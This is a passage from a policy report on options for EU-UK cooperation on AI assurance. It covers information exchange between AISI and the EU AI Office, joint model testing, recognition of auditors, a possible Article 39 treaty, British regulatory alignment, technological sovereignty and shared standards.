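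Nobody appears to have proposed an EU-UK programme specifically on AI control. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest joint research on verification methods and risk thresholds, which would cover some of the same topics. Such research could be funded through Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, with which Britain has been associated since January 2024. The Commission could invite bids for research on monitoring AI agents, and universities in Edinburgh and Munich, for example, could apply together without a new treaty. But Horizon Europe ends in 2027, so a longer project would depend on its successor and on Britain's access to it.

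### Four levels of ambition

These proposals range from arrangements that officials could make in a few months to a treaty that would require new British law. None has a published budget, so the table describes the kind of spending, not the amount.

| | Law needed | Money needed | What Britain gains | What the EU gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange between AISI and the AI Office | None for non-confidential material | Staff time | Insight into how the regulator judges evidence | AISI's testing experience |
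| Joint testing programme | None for open models; developers' consent to share confidential results | Computing, translators and permanent staff | Tests in more languages and a check on AISI's results | Trained testers and a check on the AI Office's results |
| Recognition of assurance providers | None for voluntary audits | Accreditation and a common standard of competence | A larger market for its auditors | More qualified auditors to choose from |
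| Full recognition agreement | A treaty, and probably a British AI law | Assessment bodies and market supervision | Fewer repeat assessments for exporters | Fewer repeat assessments if Britain introduces its own, and closer British rules |

### Exchange between AISI and the AI Office

The Commission already has a suitable model for cooperation with the UK. In May 2024, its digital department signed an administrative arrangement with Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator. Niestadt reports that the two planned joint training, expert discussions, and studies on subjects such as protecting minors. The AI Office belongs to the same Commission department and has a similar arrangement with Singapore's institute, so officials could work from existing texts.

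AISI's position is only partly comparable to Ofcom's. Ofcom and the Commission enforce similar laws and can compare how they investigate companies, whereas AISI does not enforce any laws. But AISI could still explain to the AI Office how it builds intrusion tasks and finds faults in them, and the AI Office could explain what it considers adequate evidence under the Code of Practice. That explanation would help AISI design tests, since developers are more likely to cooperate with a test whose results they can also show to their regulator.

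The EU would probably gain more from cooperation than the UK at first. In early 2025, Thurnherr and colleagues counted 16 models that AISI had evaluated and none that the AI Office had. The gap narrowed when the AI Office took part in the Network's third exercise later that year.

Confidential findings are harder to exchange because Article 78 of the AI Act may not allow the AI Office to share them with AISI, which is not a regulator. AISI worries that Californian companies may hesitate to show it unfinished models if its staff speak to the AI Office every week. The two bodies could reassure developers by publishing a list of what AISI will not pass on without the developer's consent.

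Officials could also raise serious cyber risks in the EU-UK cyber dialogue, which has met every December since 2023. But governments use it to discuss threats and policy, and an annual meeting is too infrequent for warnings about a new model.

Britain and the EU have gone further in other fields. They expected to sign a treaty in February 2026 on cooperation between competition authorities, according to the UK government's *Minutes of the fourth meeting* (2026) of the council that oversees their trade agreement. AISI and the AI Office might eventually want something similar for confidential evidence, but they can compare methods without it.

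### A joint testing programme

Starting with models already on sale, as Thurnherr and colleagues suggest, would be practical because AISI can buy access to them like any customer and the AI Office can use its legal powers if necessary. Both could run the same 200 intrusion tasks on the public version of the Californian model and compare the results task by task.

A programme with the EU could also cover languages that the Network has neglected. The Network's exercise in February 2025 included only two of the EU's 24 official languages, English and French. Safeguards that work in English might fail in Latvian or Maltese, and member states could provide native speakers to test them. The UK would also benefit, because people there speak many of these languages and an attacker can use any of them.

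The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI and the AI Office to specialise so they would not duplicate work. Specialising is sensible for building tests but risky for running them. If only AISI could test for intrusion, the AI Office would have to defend a fine on the Californian company with evidence it had not produced and might not fully understand. The company's lawyers would also ask why a foreign government's laboratory was doing the regulator's work. AISI could instead build the intrusion test while the AI Office built one for manipulation, and both bodies could run both tests.

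The programme would cost more than an exchange, since somebody has to pay for computing and maintain the tests between exercises. Part of the infrastructure already exists in EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership. Britain joined it in May 2024, and British researchers can use its machines and bid for its grants. The partners might be able to test open models there, but EuroHPC would be of little help with closed models, which usually have to stay on the developer's computers.

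An attempt to bring Britain into SAFE, an EU defence fund, failed over cost, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed that the reported price was too high. A testing programme would cost far less, and Britain and the EU could avoid arguing over a common budget by each paying for its own laboratory. They would still need to agree who pays for shared work such as translation.

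### Recognition of assurance providers

AISI and the AI Office test only a few models, while private companies audit ordinary AI products. Suppose a London auditor checks the message sorter from Leeds for bias, and a clinic in Lyon wants to know whether it can trust the auditor. If Britain and the EU had agreed on what a competent auditor must know and do, the clinic could rely on the auditor's qualifications and read the audit report for itself. The report would not replace any assessment the AI Act requires.

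Recognition requires a standard of competence, though not a treaty, and Britain is still developing that standard. techUK's *One year on* (2026) lists the government's four immediate actions from 2025: a consortium to professionalise the market, a skills framework, work on auditors' access to information, and an innovation fund. According to techUK, the consortium started only in June 2026. The EU would have little to recognise until the consortium has settled what British auditors should be able to do.

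Cooperation can start sooner on frontier testing, because the EU's Code of Practice requires independent evaluators, who may be British. AISI and the AI Office could publish shared criteria for deciding which evaluators are qualified. Apollo Research in London might then win work more easily from developers that sell in Europe. Developers would have more evaluators whose competence the regulator was unlikely to question.

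The British consortium would need to be careful about who sets the standard. techUK, which leads the consortium's industry group, is also campaigning for recognition, and some techUK members would profit from a low standard. EU officials would have more reason to trust the result if UKAS assessed the auditors and Britain published how many had failed.

### A full recognition agreement

A treaty under Article 39 of the AI Act could let British bodies assess high-risk AI systems against EU rules, but it would help only with products that need an outside assessor.

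If the message sorter counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, a notified body must check both the device and its AI. British bodies lost their power to certify medical devices for the EU market after Brexit. Under a treaty that covered only AI, a British body could check the AI, but the firm in Leeds would still have to hire an EU body to check the device, and it would be simpler to have that body check both. For products like this, Britain would also need recognition under the medical device rules.

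The trade agreement between Britain and the EU has some recognition for particular sectors, including inspections of medicine factories, but no general recognition of conformity assessment. Britain asked for that in the 2020 negotiations and the EU refused. The European Parliament acknowledges that the agreement removed tariffs and quotas but not other barriers, such as compliance checks. In the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026), the leaders said they had reviewed the agreement and found that it "functions effectively", despite "certain barriers" that need further efforts, which leaves room for new talks without committing either side to them.

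The EU also has less to gain than Britain. The EU accounted for 45% of Britain's trade in 2025, while Britain accounts for a much smaller share of the EU's. Britain still accepts the EU's CE mark on many products, so European manufacturers already have much of what a deal could give them. Under a deal, EU assessment bodies would also face new British competitors. To interest the Commission, Britain would probably have to offer something else, most obviously closer alignment with EU law.

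### British law and the price of alignment

Data protection is one example of how Britain gets wide access to the EU market. In December 2025, the Commission renewed its decisions that British data protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, which lets personal data move freely to Britain until December 2031. The Commission could do this because Britain had kept most of the data protection law it had as a member state. The AI Act has never been part of British law, because the EU adopted it four years after Britain left.

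Britain has promised to keep its food rules in line with the EU's as they change. Edwicker cites a government estimate that the food agreement could add up to £5.1 billion a year to the economy. A similar deal on AI would require Britain to adopt the AI Act's product rules and later changes to them, and nobody seems to have estimated the benefit. The EU has already rewritten parts of the Act and postponed others before they took effect, so Britain would be committing itself to rules that are still changing.

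Britain has no AI law of its own to compare with the EU's. In March 2025, a member of the House of Lords introduced an Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill that would have created a central AI authority. Niestadt found that it had made no significant progress a year later. Such bills lapse when a parliamentary session ends, and a new session had begun by June 2026. However, Taylor (2026) reports in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that pressure for legislation is growing.

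A new British law would not necessarily make mutual recognition easier. A law giving AISI the right to test frontier models would strengthen joint testing but would not help with recognition for medical devices or biometric systems. A law copied from the EU's could also add to American complaints about British digital rules, and AISI depends on American developers.

Both sides also have political red lines. According to the Centre for European Reform (2026), the British government rules out returning to the single market, the customs union or free movement, and the EU rules out "cherry-picking", in which a non-member selects only the parts of the market it likes. Recognition for AI products alone would look very much like cherry-picking, but exchanging test records would not, because it gives nobody access to a market.

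Britain's red lines may change. In October, the government told MPs that Andy Burnham would set out options for the long-term relationship with the EU around the time of the summit. If Britain rejoined the single market, it would have to adopt much of the EU's product law, probably including the AI Act, and would have little need for a separate recognition agreement.

### Autonomy and technological sovereignty

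Shepherd reports that in their joint statement, the leaders promised to work together on technology "while safeguarding our regulatory autonomy". The trade agreement also confirms each side's right to regulate. Neither prevents joint testing. If AISI and the AI Office both find that the Californian model completes 60% of the intrusion tasks, the AI Office can demand better safeguards while Britain can choose not to act, so both keep their autonomy. Equivalence would constrain the EU more, because it would have to let products onto its market under rules that the UK Parliament could change.

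The EU's pursuit of technological sovereignty, or less dependence on foreign technology, could do more damage to trade in AI. techUK's *Protecting Sovereignty Through Partnership* (2026) objects to the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act, which sorts providers into four tiers. The highest tiers are only for companies owned and controlled from within the EU, so a British company could be excluded from them even if it passed every technical test.

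techUK estimates that exclusion would cost the British economy between £19.55 billion and £22.34 billion over five years. At the upper end, that is about £4.5 billion a year. Britain exported £412.8 billion of digitally delivered services in 2025, around 36% of them to the EU, so the yearly loss would equal about 3% of those exports to the EU. The two measures are not quite the same, but the comparison gives an idea of scale. The estimate comes from a trade association that wants the rule changed, and it assumes that Britain is shut out. On the other hand, it leaves out what British companies would have to spend to qualify for the lower tiers.

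techUK wants the EU to treat Britain as a trusted country and judge providers by technical security instead of nationality. That would give AI assurance a larger role, since somebody would have to test the security. But tests cannot answer the EU's whole concern. No security test could have predicted the American order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. A European hospital that depends on a British provider might reasonably ask what a British government could order that provider to do.

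The EU could keep ownership rules for services whose sudden loss would be dangerous and accept technical evidence for the rest. A British promise not to interrupt those services would help, although its reliability would depend on the government making it. The dispute is about who may sell to European customers, so it is no reason for AISI and the AI Office to stop testing models together.

### Common standards without a treaty

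Britain has kept one strong link to EU product rules through the British Standards Institution, which still belongs to CEN and CENELEC. British experts can therefore help write the standards for the AI Act. Members must also adopt European standards as national standards and withdraw any conflicting national ones, so a British firm will be able to work from the same text as an EU competitor.

However, the text will have a different status in the EU and the UK. The Tony Blair Institute notes that the Commission uses standards as a regulatory tool, while Britain mostly treats them as voluntary. If the firm in Leeds follows a harmonised standard, the products it sells in the EU are presumed to comply with the AI Act, but in the UK the standard only helps it convince customers.

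In 2024, the institute found that CEN and CENELEC disagreed with the British Standards Institution over whether to use ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, for the AI Act. It found more agreement on ISO/IEC 42005, which covers AI system impact assessments. Both the British Standards Institution and the Commission's research centre considered it useful.

Common standards would save British companies some work even if the EU never recognised British assessors. A company could design its accuracy tests once, keep one set of records and give them to a notified body in the EU. It would still have to pay for that body's assessment, but it would be less likely to fail for having tested the wrong thing. After several years of working from the same standards, British and EU assessors would also have results to compare, which negotiators of a recognition agreement do not have today.
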